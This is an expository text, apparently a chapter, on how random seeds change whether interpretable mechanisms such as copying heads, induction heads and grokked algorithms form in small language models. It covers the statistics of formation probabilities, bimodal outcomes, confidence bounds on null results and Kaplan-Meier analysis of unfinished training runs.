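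A κ of 0.5 does not prove that the runs contain different mechanisms. Small models are often nearly undecided between two options, so a tiny difference in the weights can change the answer. Some of the variation may also come from the test. The seeds differed widely on measures of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to small, unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias. A researcher has to test for a mechanism to find out whether one run has it and another lacks it. Van der Wal and colleagues leave that test on their own seeds to future work, but they note that step 1,000 matches the point where other researchers saw induction heads and other circuits form in Pythia and similar models.

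### A copying task that some runs never learn

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested for specific skills in Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds each. The sizes, checkpoints and seed labels match those in the PolyPythias release, so these are almost certainly the same fifty runs.

The main task in Baherwani and colleagues' study is copying. The model is given a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply that digit. They count the skill as learned if the correct token is the model's most likely next token at the final checkpoint. If it is, they search the earlier checkpoints for the first one that gets it right. They assume that a model does not lose the skill once it has it, and report that this held in their data.

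All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned the task, as did all ten at 410 million. At the smaller sizes, only some runs had learned it by the end of training. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the training step at which they did so varied a good deal between seeds of the same size. So two researchers could each train one small model with the same recipe but different seeds, test it on this prompt, and honestly report opposite findings about whether it has the skill.

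Other tasks gave different patterns. The ability to complete a word that the model has already seen, which Baherwani and colleagues identify with induction heads, appeared early in training even in the smaller models. At the other extreme, most seeds at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) often lacked indirect object identification, the ability to work out who received the keys. Interpretability researchers first described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and a run from another seed might not have had one.

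Baherwani and colleagues then asked what changes inside a model when the skill appears. They took the first checkpoint that solves the prompt and the checkpoint saved just before it. For one head at a time, they replaced its attention pattern (the weights it gives to preceding tokens) in the earlier checkpoint with its pattern from the later one, and left everything else unchanged. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, then copied in the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest gains together.

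This recovered most of the later checkpoint's improvement. Two of the heads had interpretable roles, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. Copying in more heads raised the probability further. This matters for claims of absence because a checkpoint can fail a task completely even when most of what it needs is already in place. The earlier checkpoint could move the right information and turn it into the right answer, but its heads attended to the wrong tokens.

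The experiment covers only the last stage of learning, since the two checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart. Each 1,000 steps of Pythia's training covers about 2 billion tokens, and a gradual rise within that interval would look the same as a sudden one. This weakens Baherwani and colleagues' argument against Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute sudden jumps to the choice of metric. Baherwani and colleagues base their argument on a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, which also jumps here.

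### One prompt per task

Unlike the running example, which tests 40 prompts on one seed, this study tests ten seeds on only one prompt per task. A run that fails to copy this string of digits might succeed on another, or the reverse. The criterion is also all-or-nothing, so a model that gives the right digit a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% counts as not having learned the task.

Baherwani and colleagues say they used single prompts because the step at which the skill appears differs from prompt to prompt, which blurs the trends. In an appendix, they check several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models. For each prompt, they again find the 16 most important heads and measure the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. The average overlap is 0.229, compared with 0.048 for heads chosen at random.

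This overlap is well above chance, which supports the claim that a run uses partly the same heads for different copying prompts, but it is modest, equivalent to about six shared heads out of 16. The two sets share ten heads in the original run but only two in seed 9, which is hardly more than chance. The counts in every column of the published table add up exactly as they would if just two prompts were compared, so the check is small.

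The table also lists only seven of the ten seeds, which matters more for claims of absence. It includes only seeds that copy correctly on every prompt, so the other three presumably failed at least one. If so, all ten runs learned to copy on the original prompt at this size, but seven out of ten is the better figure for copying in general. The two figures give quite different estimates of the formation probability, the share of runs under one recipe in which a mechanism forms. Ten successes in ten runs put it above 74% with 95% confidence, while seven in ten give a 95% interval of 35% to 93%.

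Baherwani and colleagues suggest that results may differ between prompts because one part of the model does the copying while another controls when copying happens. The model may learn to use its copying heads on different kinds of prompt at different times. If so, a run that fails on a prompt could have the mechanism but not use it there. This explanation is untested, but researchers can guard against wrongly concluding that the mechanism is absent by measuring the heads directly as well as the output.

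The same appendices contain a null result that is easy to overinterpret. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models with four seeds, some from scratch and some after a preliminary phase on synthetic data. None of the models could copy after 5,000 steps. The researchers suspect the cause is the training dataset, which they had to change because the original is no longer available. But 5,000 steps is 3.5% of Pythia's full training, so the models may have needed longer. Even if they had trained long enough, zero successes in four runs from scratch would be consistent with a formation probability of up to 53%. The researchers also warn that four seeds give little statistical power.

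### How both studies can be right

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that training is largely stable, while Baherwani and colleagues, apparently using the same fifty runs, conclude that skills appear at random. Both conclusions can hold because averaging over many questions hides differences between runs on individual questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions, each of which needs its own skill, and each run has an even chance of learning each skill, independently of the others. Every run will score close to 50%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 1.1 points. The scores make the recipe look very stable, even though any given run has only a 50% chance of being able to answer any given question. Real runs have far more in common, which is why κ is 0.5 and not zero, but averaging over questions hides the differences between them in the same way.

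Van der Wal and colleagues plot the median and the middle half of the ten runs, so the two lowest runs could lack a skill entirely without changing the plot. Benchmark accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether a run has a particular mechanism. At 410 million parameters, seed 4 is one of the two outliers with falling accuracy, but it is also one of the seven runs that copied correctly on every prompt. Seeds 2 and 8 have normal accuracy but did not copy correctly on every prompt.

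A researcher can therefore cite the stability of benchmark scores across runs as a reason to use only one run when making a claim about those scores, but not when testing for a mechanism.

A plausible reason smaller models fail more often is that they have fewer attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which the model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each of which depends on three particular input bits. The model learned these dependencies in sudden jumps, and different seeds learned them in different orders. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right input bits, the delay before learning disappeared. Adding heads helped throughout, and they hypothesise that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more heads make success more likely.

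The Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters have 48, 144 and 384 attention heads. Under that hypothesis, if each head had a 1% chance of developing a certain pattern during training, the pattern would form in 38% of runs of the smallest model, 76% of the middle one and 98% of the largest. These figures are only illustrative, because heads in one model are not independent and copying needs at least two of them. But the mechanism could form at any size and would just form less often in smaller models, so a researcher with one run of each size would see what looks like a threshold. Other work has found similarly bimodal outcomes, in which runs of the same recipe either solve a task or fail it.

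### Induction heads form reliably, within limits

Mechanisms differ in how much they depend on the seed, and induction heads depend on it very little. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, mostly used a GPT-2-style model with two layers and 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. To detect induction heads, they gave the model a string of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of the same string, and measured how much attention each head paid, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence. They defined the onset as the training step at which the best head's score starts to climb.

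Researchers trained models with six combinations of batch size (the number of sequences the model processes in each training step) and context size (the length of those sequences), using three seeds for each. Induction heads formed in every run, and the 95% intervals for the onset were narrow. Three seeds are too few to show much about how often a mechanism fails to form, but the six combinations can be pooled if the chance of failure is the same in each. With no failures in 18 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is about 15%.

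The onset depends heavily on the recipe. Across 35 models, Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training steps before induction heads start to form is about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C the context size. With batches of 512 and a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 780 steps. With batches of 16 and a context of 64, it gives about 15,600. A researcher who compared these two recipes at step 5,000 would find induction heads in one and not in the other, although both go on to form them. Comparing them after the same number of tokens would reverse the problem, because the first recipe needs about 400 million tokens and the second about 16 million.

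Aoyama and colleagues also claim that the onset of induction heads does not depend on model size. This is a null result, and their data rule out a large effect of size but not a moderate one. In their regression, the exponent for model size is −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. At the ends of this interval, a model ten times larger would start to form induction heads after 26% fewer steps or 33% more. Across their full range, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steps before onset would roughly halve or nearly double.

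This fits better with Baherwani and colleagues' results than it first appears to. Their small models also learned the task closest to induction heads early, though some never learned the digit-copying prompt. A model can have induction heads and still fail to copy some strings. Trott's previous-token heads also appeared at a consistent point in training across seeds.

Aoyama and colleagues found several limits to the reliable formation of induction heads. None formed at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16. With only four tokens to look at, a head gives each a quarter of its attention by chance, so the researchers simulated random attention to set a detection threshold. A head would need a score above 0.72 at a context size of 4, or 0.16 at a context size of 16, to count as better than chance. This threshold guards against false detections but makes weak induction heads hard to detect, so at the shortest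 contexts the null result rules out only strong ones.

A further experiment used 60 models, each trained on generated text with a different combination of two rates: how often a token recurs, and how often the token that followed it the first time follows it again. Induction heads formed only when both rates were high enough, with a fairly clear boundary.

More seeds would be most useful near the boundary of the region where induction heads form. All six combinations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated have a context size of at least 64, well inside that region, so their narrow intervals show only that the seed matters little when conditions are favourable. Near the boundary, each combination has only one run, so a failure could mean either that the data cannot produce induction heads or that another seed would have produced them.

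## Mechanisms that form in some training runs and not in others

If one training run lacks a mechanism, the recipe may be unable to produce it, or may produce it only with other seeds. A recipe's formation probability is the chance that a run with a new seed and a stated length of training ends with the mechanism. This probability is zero if the recipe cannot form the mechanism and above zero if other seeds can produce it.

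Researchers with several runs usually report a mean and a standard deviation, which describe an on-or-off outcome badly. Suppose seven of ten runs have a copying mechanism and score 100% on a copying test, while the other three lack it and score 0%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 48 points. These figures suggest that a typical model copies correctly about 70% of the time, but none of the ten does, and one standard deviation above the mean is an impossible 118%. The standard deviation also adds no information, because for a yes-or-no outcome it can be calculated from the mean and the number of runs. Reporting that seven of ten runs have the mechanism is shorter and more accurate.

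### Hundreds of runs at each size

Few researchers train enough runs to see whether the outcomes are bimodal, meaning that they form two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes, with 250 runs at each size for a counting task and 200 for an addition task. They varied the number of layers and the number of heads per layer separately. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had lengths of up to 30, and test sequences had length 60. In the addition task, training sums had lengths of up to 35, and test sums had length 40. The models wrote each sum backwards, with markers for matching up the digits, because earlier researchers had found that this helps with longer sums.

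At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that almost always failed on the longer sequences and another that often succeeded. Zhao and colleagues counted an addition run as a success if it got more than 20% of the longer sums right. They tracked the share of successful runs (the ability's formation probability) and the average accuracy of those runs. Both rose gradually as the models grew, except for a jump between two and three layers, but the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value at a particular size.

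On counting, average accuracy first fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues added heads. Accuracy among the successful runs (here, those above 50%) rose throughout, so the initial fall came from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded. Over part of the range, a model with fewer heads was more likely to have the ability than one with more.

### How a gradual rise looks like a threshold

Most researchers who study model size do one training run at each size. Suppose that a mechanism's formation probability rises smoothly over five sizes, from 5% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. With one run per size, there is a 72% chance of a clean step, with the mechanism absent up to some size and present at every larger one. The step may come just before or just after the middle size (29% each), or between the two smallest or two largest sizes (14% combined). Two researchers could therefore find sharp thresholds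 at different sizes when the probability actually rises smoothly. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model would lack a mechanism that a smaller one has.

Zhao and colleagues show this effect in their counting data. They plotted accuracy against model size for each of 250 seed numbers and picked out two extremes, so neither curve is typical. Accuracy jumps at one size for seed 93 and rises almost steadily for seed 205. They also note that the same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

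In the dispute over emergent abilities, Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the jumps in single runs are real, contrary to Schaeffer and colleagues, but that the probability of a jump changes gradually with model size, contrary to Wei and colleagues. They still expect a minimum size below which no run succeeds, and they find that just above it, runs split abruptly into those that succeed and those that fail. In their data, this split appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which a single run first shows an ability can be much larger than the size the ability needs.

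### Testing for two groups

A histogram can suggest two groups by chance, so Zhao and colleagues also used Hartigan's dip test. The test uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of runs at or below each score. If the scores have one peak, the curve steepens up to the peak and then flattens, whereas with two peaks it flattens in the gap between them and then steepens again. The test finds the closest-fitting cumulative curve that a single-peaked distribution could have, and the "dip" is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. A small p-value means that scores drawn from a single-peaked distribution would rarely produce such a large dip.

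The dip test is weakest when one group is small. If every run scores exactly 0% or 100%, the dip is half the smaller group's share of runs, so it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.05 when one run in ten succeeds. With 80 runs, the dip has to reach roughly 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level, so 80 runs are barely enough to detect a mechanism that forms in a tenth of runs. A non-significant result on ten runs is therefore poor evidence that they form a single group.

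The split could still come from the metric, because exact-match accuracy exaggerates small differences between models, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue for five-digit sums. To check this, Zhao and colleagues instead took the largest loss on any single token in each test sequence and averaged it over sequences. This measure has no cut-off, yet the addition runs still formed two groups.

A continuous measure gives similar models similar scores, but a gap between the groups will remain if training rarely produces models that belong there. Taking the worst token in each sequence also makes differences larger, although Zhao and colleagues defend the choice because errors are rare and an average over tokens would hide them. Their experiments on question answering and grammar used ordinary loss instead, and the dip test was still significant in both.

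### Partly retrained language models

Training a large language model 80 times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated independent runs with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the smaller model, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

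When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above, and above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The dip test on the loss at the 10% mixture gave p < 0.001. The larger model, with only 20 runs per mixture, showed the same pattern at lower shares of MMLU data.

These results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than those from the synthetic tasks. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model did not produce a valid answer. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether the model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The comparison between sizes is also confounded, because the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two.

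The runs are not independent either, because all 80 copies share the weights of every earlier layer. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, used a similar shortcut with image classifiers and argued that it understates the variation between seeds. With Qwen2.5 it could also overstate it, because the procedure damages a working model and measures whether it recovers, and recovery may be all-or-nothing even if the original learning was not.

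Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per setting. For "My dog who doesn't bark does run", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Does my dog who doesn't bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my dog who bark does run?" The training questions fit both rules, and the test contained only sentences for which the rules give different questions. The three-layer models' scores formed one group around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of six-layer models scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their mean would match that of the three-layer models, but none of them would behave like a typical three-layer model.

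*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reported that runs of one recurrent network, differing only in seed, got the first word right on between 17% and 90% of unfamiliar sentences in a question-formation task. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 seeds on each of several datasets for the same task. Every run scored 100% on ordinary test sentences. On unfamiliar sentences, the runs that stabilised during training ended at either 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between the rules that produce these two scores. For the unstable runs, whether the model has the rule that scores 100% depends on the checkpoint, so a formation probability means little unless the researcher says how stable the behaviour must be.

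### Why the seed can decide the outcome

The best explanation of such splits comes from a study of a much simpler network. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave a one-layer transformer a list of 100 items with their labels, then one of those items again without its label. The network could supply the missing label by copying it from the list or by memorising every item's label during training. (One layer is enough to copy here because each token contains both an item and its label, whereas an induction head has to combine that information from two tokens.) The network memorised the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to copy when it had far more. Near 10,000, the outcome depended on the seed.

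In their theory, one part of the network learns to copy while another part memorises. Copying starts slowly, and what drives it is the remaining error, which shrinks as memorisation proceeds. If memorisation finishes first, copying never forms. When there are too many items to memorise, the time that copying needs is approximately

T ≈ N √(2π) × e^(−β₀)

where N is the length of the list and β₀ is how strongly, in the initial random weights, the network attends to a matching item. Because β₀ is in the exponent, small differences matter. A run that starts at −0.2 needs about 49% longer than one that starts at 0.2. If the time available before memorisation finishes falls between the two, the run that starts at 0.2 learns to copy and the one that starts at −0.2 never does. Few runs learn late, because the remaining error has almost gone by then. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near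 the threshold and found the predicted pattern, in which runs either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn at all in about 450,000 steps.

The formation probability also depended on the balance of labels in each list, a detail few researchers would include when describing their recipe. In the standard data, the labels were random, so one label usually outnumbered the other slightly. When Nguyen and Reddy made every list contain exactly 50 of each label, many more seeds failed to learn copying. The slight imbalance gives the network a weak clue to the answer, and learning to use that clue pushes it towards copying.

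This theory covers an artificial task on which two solutions compete, and it may not explain every split between training runs. Baherwani and colleagues, for instance, attribute missing skills in the smaller Pythia models to the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern.

### Splits in the heads themselves

Zhao and colleagues measured what models could do but did not examine which components were responsible. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, also looked at attention heads. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In training, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, so a model could learn either rule. The test used strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

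Models with two or three layers learned one rule or the other, depending on their settings and seed. Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones, which is a sign of bad nesting. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. None of the one-layer models learned that rule or had such a head.

The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues made all heads attend equally to every earlier token, which removed any such pattern. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average. The effects on the unfamiliar strings were large, and models with one type of these heads became better at applying the nesting rule. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings could have reported that the heads have no effect.

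### What zero formations can show

The formation probability determines how much evidence a failed run provides. If 30% of runs form a mechanism, a single run misses it 70% of the time. Three runs all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and ten runs all miss it 3% of the time. If no run forms the mechanism, the 95% upper bound on the formation probability comes from the formula for a model that fails every prompt, with runs in place of prompts.

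| Runs, none with the mechanism | 95% upper bound on formation probability | Chance of this result if 30% of runs form it | Chance if 10% of runs form it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% | 35% |
| 29 | 10% | 0.003% | 5% |

If a mechanism is missing from a single training run, then at 95% confidence we can rule out only recipes that form it more than 95% of the time. Published work often uses three seeds, and a mechanism missing from all three could still form in most runs of the same recipe. PolyPythias has ten runs per size, so a mechanism missing from every run at one size could still have a 26% chance of forming in each run.

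The strongest null result in Zhao and colleagues' study is that every one-layer model failed the counting task at length 60, whatever its width. They report 250 seeds per size for this task, so the upper bound on the success rate at each width is about 1.2%. The same models were nearly perfect at length 30, which shows that training had worked, and deeper models succeeded at length 60 on the same data. The failure at every width also suggests that the obstacle is depth, not the number of parameters. These results support a claim of absence for one-layer models trained in this way. They do not prove that one layer cannot do the task, as the argument about induction heads does for that mechanism, and a different training recipe might still succeed.

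The minimum depth for addition is less certain. Zhao and colleagues report in their main text that successful runs suddenly appear at three layers, but an appendix lists two-layer models among those whose scores split most clearly into two groups. If some two-layer runs succeed, three layers is not the minimum.

Qin and colleagues report a similarly credible null result, about data rather than size. When they removed every sentence in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct question rule, which puts the probability of learning it from such data below about 6%. Most seeds learned the rule when the data included those sentences.

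Training runs can also be clustered, as prompts can. If Li and colleagues' 90 one-layer models were independent and equally likely to form the mechanism, they would give an upper bound of 3.3% on the probability that it forms. But for each combination of settings, they paired five sets of initial weights with three data orders, so the 90 runs contain at most 30 different initialisations. If the initial weights largely determine whether the mechanism forms, the bound is closer to 10%.

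### Overall scores usually form one group

There is good evidence that the seed makes little difference to a model's overall performance. Picard trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the scores formed a single peak. The best and worst seeds were 1.8 points apart. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths on the same data. With the longest training, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and most of that was noise from the limited size of the test set. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were 0.02 points better than average on the other.

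Language models from different training runs behave similarly on broad measures. Zhao and colleagues plotted the distribution of training loss across 80 of their runs and found a single smooth, nearly symmetric peak. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation of scores between seeds was below one point on every benchmark except two, which had fewer than 200 questions each.

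This evidence is consistent with the splits, because runs with similar averages can differ in single skills, as they do in PolyPythias. A mechanism that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand would lower the average loss by 0.002 nats. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the five runs that trained normally had perplexities (a measure of average prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, a range of about 0.036 nats in loss. The mechanism's effect would be a small fraction of that range, so nobody could tell from the average loss which runs had it.

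Jordan found the same thing for individual images. About 36% of his fully trained networks classified one test image correctly, and about 61% classified another correctly. The two outcomes were almost independent, so these differences cancelled out in the average. He names two exceptions to his finding: unstable training, and test data that differ from the training data. The second describes most of the tasks on which researchers have found splits, including longer sums, unfamiliar sentences and unfamiliar brackets.

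Agreement between seeds can also hide a shared failure. All ten of Madaan and colleagues' models scored close to 26% on MMLU in its standard format, where guessing gives 25%, so a researcher could have concluded that the recipe does not produce the knowledge needed for the test. But the same models scored 37% when they were evaluated on the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the answer letters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mixture improved suddenly on the standard format after about 800 billion tokens, and the ten smaller models had stopped at 210 billion. More seeds would not have corrected the insensitive format or the short training.

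Runs do not always form one group in overall performance either. *Through the Looking Glass* reports eight runs that differed only in initial weights and data order, and three of them ended with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was the same. Accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, was relatively stable.

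Some internal structures form in every run that researchers have checked. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training in which 160-million-parameter Pythia models do worse than chance at choosing between names, because they favour the repeated one. All nine runs show this effect, with accuracy at the lowest point averaging 28%. Nine out of nine gives a 95% lower bound of 72% on the probability that the effect forms in a run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model, which by the same calculation gives a lower bound of 47%. The timing can be consistent too. In Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs, the standard deviation of the step at which induction heads began to form was between about 2% and 15%.

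Some mechanisms also vary by degree instead of being simply present or absent. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) scores small models from 0 to 1 on how they resolve conflicting information in a prompt, with three seeds for each of 25 training settings. In 13 settings the three seeds' scores differed by more than 0.3, and in eight they fell on different sides of the midpoint. The averages over all seeds still followed a fairly orderly trend, and the fifteen runs in one row of settings ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Researchers should report each run's score for such mechanisms, because any cut-off between success and failure would be arbitrary.

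It is still unclear whether these differences shrink in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions agreed early in training and then diverged. They later moved closer together again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. This suggests that a single run is least representative of its training recipe at the small sizes where researchers most often report that a mechanism is absent.

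## Grokking and the time a mechanism takes to form

A formation probability refers to a stated length of training, because a run that lacks a mechanism at step 10,000 may have it at step 50,000. Grokking is the extreme case: a network fits its training examples early but handles new examples well only much later, often suddenly. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one such network learns.

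Hu and colleagues repeated Nanda's experiment with 40 seeds, training a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in addition modulo 113. A network can get every training sum right by memorising the answers, but memorising doesn't help with the other sums, where guessing is right less than 1% of the time. The general algorithm turns each number into an angle, which the network stores as sines and cosines, and adds the angles. Because a full turn brings an angle back to its starting point, the total wraps round at 113 automatically, and the algorithm works on sums the network has never seen.

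Both solutions fit the training examples perfectly, so something other than training accuracy must favour the general one. The usual explanation is weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually pushes the network towards it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the weights in 14 runs with a clear gap between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the overall size of the weights was smaller at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42.

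Across Kataria's runs, the gap between fitting the training sums and generalizing to unseen ones lasted from 100 steps to more than 100,000. A checkpoint from inside the gap gets every training sum right and almost every other sum wrong. With thousands of unseen sums to test, a researcher can show very precisely that this checkpoint lacks the general algorithm. But she would be wrong to conclude that the training recipe doesn't produce it, and testing more prompts would only make her more confident in that conclusion.

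### Looking inside the network during the wait

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking vs. Learning* that whether a researcher can see a mechanism forming before it affects accuracy depends on the task. In a modular-addition network, they measured how far each neuron specialised in a single frequency of sine and cosine, as the general algorithm requires. This measure rose throughout the plateau in test accuracy.

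Their second task came from physics. The network saw a 16 × 16 grid of cells, each marked up or down, and had to judge whether the pattern came from an ordered or a disordered state. Networks that solve this task track how many neighbouring cells disagree. Measures of this quantity inside the network stayed roughly constant until the network generalised, so inspecting the network before then would have found no sign that the mechanism would form.

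An early sign also doesn't guarantee that a mechanism will follow. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a drop in one summary statistic of the network's activations as a precursor of grokking, but it also reports that the statistic fell in a simple network without attention that never generalised. An internal measurement can therefore justify training for longer, but the longer run is still needed to see whether the mechanism forms.

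### Unfinished runs and the Kaplan-Meier curve

Using formation time as the outcome is more informative than recording only whether a run has the mechanism at the end. Runs that end before the mechanism forms are censored, meaning their formation time is known only to exceed the length of the run. Excluding these runs makes formation look faster and more reliable than it is, and counting them as permanent failures makes it look rarer.

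Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early or are still alive when it ends, and their standard method for handling it is the Kaplan-Meier curve. Applied to training runs, the curve estimates the share that still lack the mechanism at each point in training. At each step where the mechanism forms in one or more runs, the researcher multiplies the current share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of runs that form it at that step and n is the number still training without it just before. A censored run, which ends before the mechanism forms, counts towards n until it ends.

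Suppose a researcher plans ten runs of 40,000 steps. The mechanism forms in five of them. Hardware faults stop two others at steps 20,000 and 25,000, and the remaining three reach the end without it.

| Step | What happens | Runs still waiting just before | Estimated share without the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Forms in one run | 10 | 90% |
| 15,000 | Forms in one run | 9 | 80% |
| 20,000 | One run stops early | 8 | 80% |
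| 21,000 | Forms in one run | 7 | 69% |
| 25,000 | One run stops early | 6 | 69% |
| 28,000 | Forms in one run | 5 | 55% |
| 36,000 | Forms in one run | 4 | 41% |
| 40,000 | Three runs end | 3 | 41% |

She estimates that 59% of runs form the mechanism within 40,000 steps. Counting the two faulty runs as failures would give 50%, and dropping them would give 63%. The estimates of timing differ more. The five successful runs took 22,400 steps on average, but the estimated median formation time for all runs is 36,000 steps. A colleague who read only the average and trained for 25,000 steps would miss the mechanism more often than not.

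With ten runs, the standard error of the final 41% is about 18 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 76%. The curve also doesn't show what happens after step 40,000, so she can't tell whether the last three runs were slow or would never have formed the mechanism.

The method assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to how soon the mechanism would have formed. This is usually true of hardware faults, but not when researchers stop runs that look unpromising, because the remaining runs are then the ones closest to success.

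*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) uses a simpler method for unfinished runs, which works when every run has the same length. It reports the number of successful runs, the average time over those runs, and a restricted mean that counts each unfinished run as 50,000 epochs, the full length of training. The restricted mean is the average time a run spends without the mechanism within that limit. When run lengths differ, the equivalent figure is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve, about 30,300 steps in the example.

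### How much formation times differ between seeds

The most direct evidence on variation between seeds comes from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Kataria trained networks in ten configurations (combinations of task, network width, data and training settings), with five seeds each. In the median configuration, the standard deviation of the time to generalise was 8% of the mean. According to the paper's text, the maximum was 18%, in a configuration near the boundary between settings that lead to grokking and settings that don't.

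Kataria's own table doesn't match that maximum. It omits the boundary configuration that the text describes and includes another with a spread of 68%, where only four of the five runs generalised. Those four took about 350 steps on average. If the fifth run had the full budget of 150,000 steps, it trained for more than 400 times as long without generalising, so longer training seems unlikely to help. Five seeds also give an imprecise estimate of the spread. If formation times are normally distributed, a measured spread of 8% is compatible with a true one between about 5% and 23%.

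Other studies of small networks give similar or somewhat higher figures. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports an average onset at step 3,398 over nine runs, with a standard deviation of 361 steps, or 11% of the mean. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts the variation in the delay between seeds at about 20%. The fitted rate at which the weights shrink, which is a different quantity from the grokking time, varied less between runs of the same setting, with a median of 14% across 13 settings.

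A single percentage may not show that some runs behave differently from the rest. Hu and colleagues found that a small number of their 40 modular-addition runs generalised much earlier than the others. A researcher who trained one of these first would underestimate how long to train the next. Hu and colleagues also trained an image classifier 40 times with its stabilising parts removed. Of these runs, 29 took a fast route and reached the target accuracy after about 3,530 steps, with a standard deviation of 460. Twelve took a slow route and needed about 7,260 steps, with a standard deviation of 3,010. (One run took both routes.) A budget of 5,000 steps would have been long enough for nearly all the fast runs but too short for many of the slow ones.

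Manning-Coe and colleagues induced grokking by multiplying the initial weights by a constant, which makes memorising easier. Every modular-addition run generalised. On the physics task, they trained ten seeds per setting for 100,000 epochs, and one seed persistently failed to generalise at the larger multipliers. Nine successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of roughly 55% to nearly 100% for the probability of forming the mechanism within 100,000 epochs. The failed run could be either very slow or permanently stuck.

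### Studies that leave out the unfinished runs

Some published spreads cover only the runs or settings that succeeded. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) studied a related delay in a transformer. Each input string has several possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is right. The model first guesses among the possible answers without using the selector, then suddenly starts to use it thousands of steps later.

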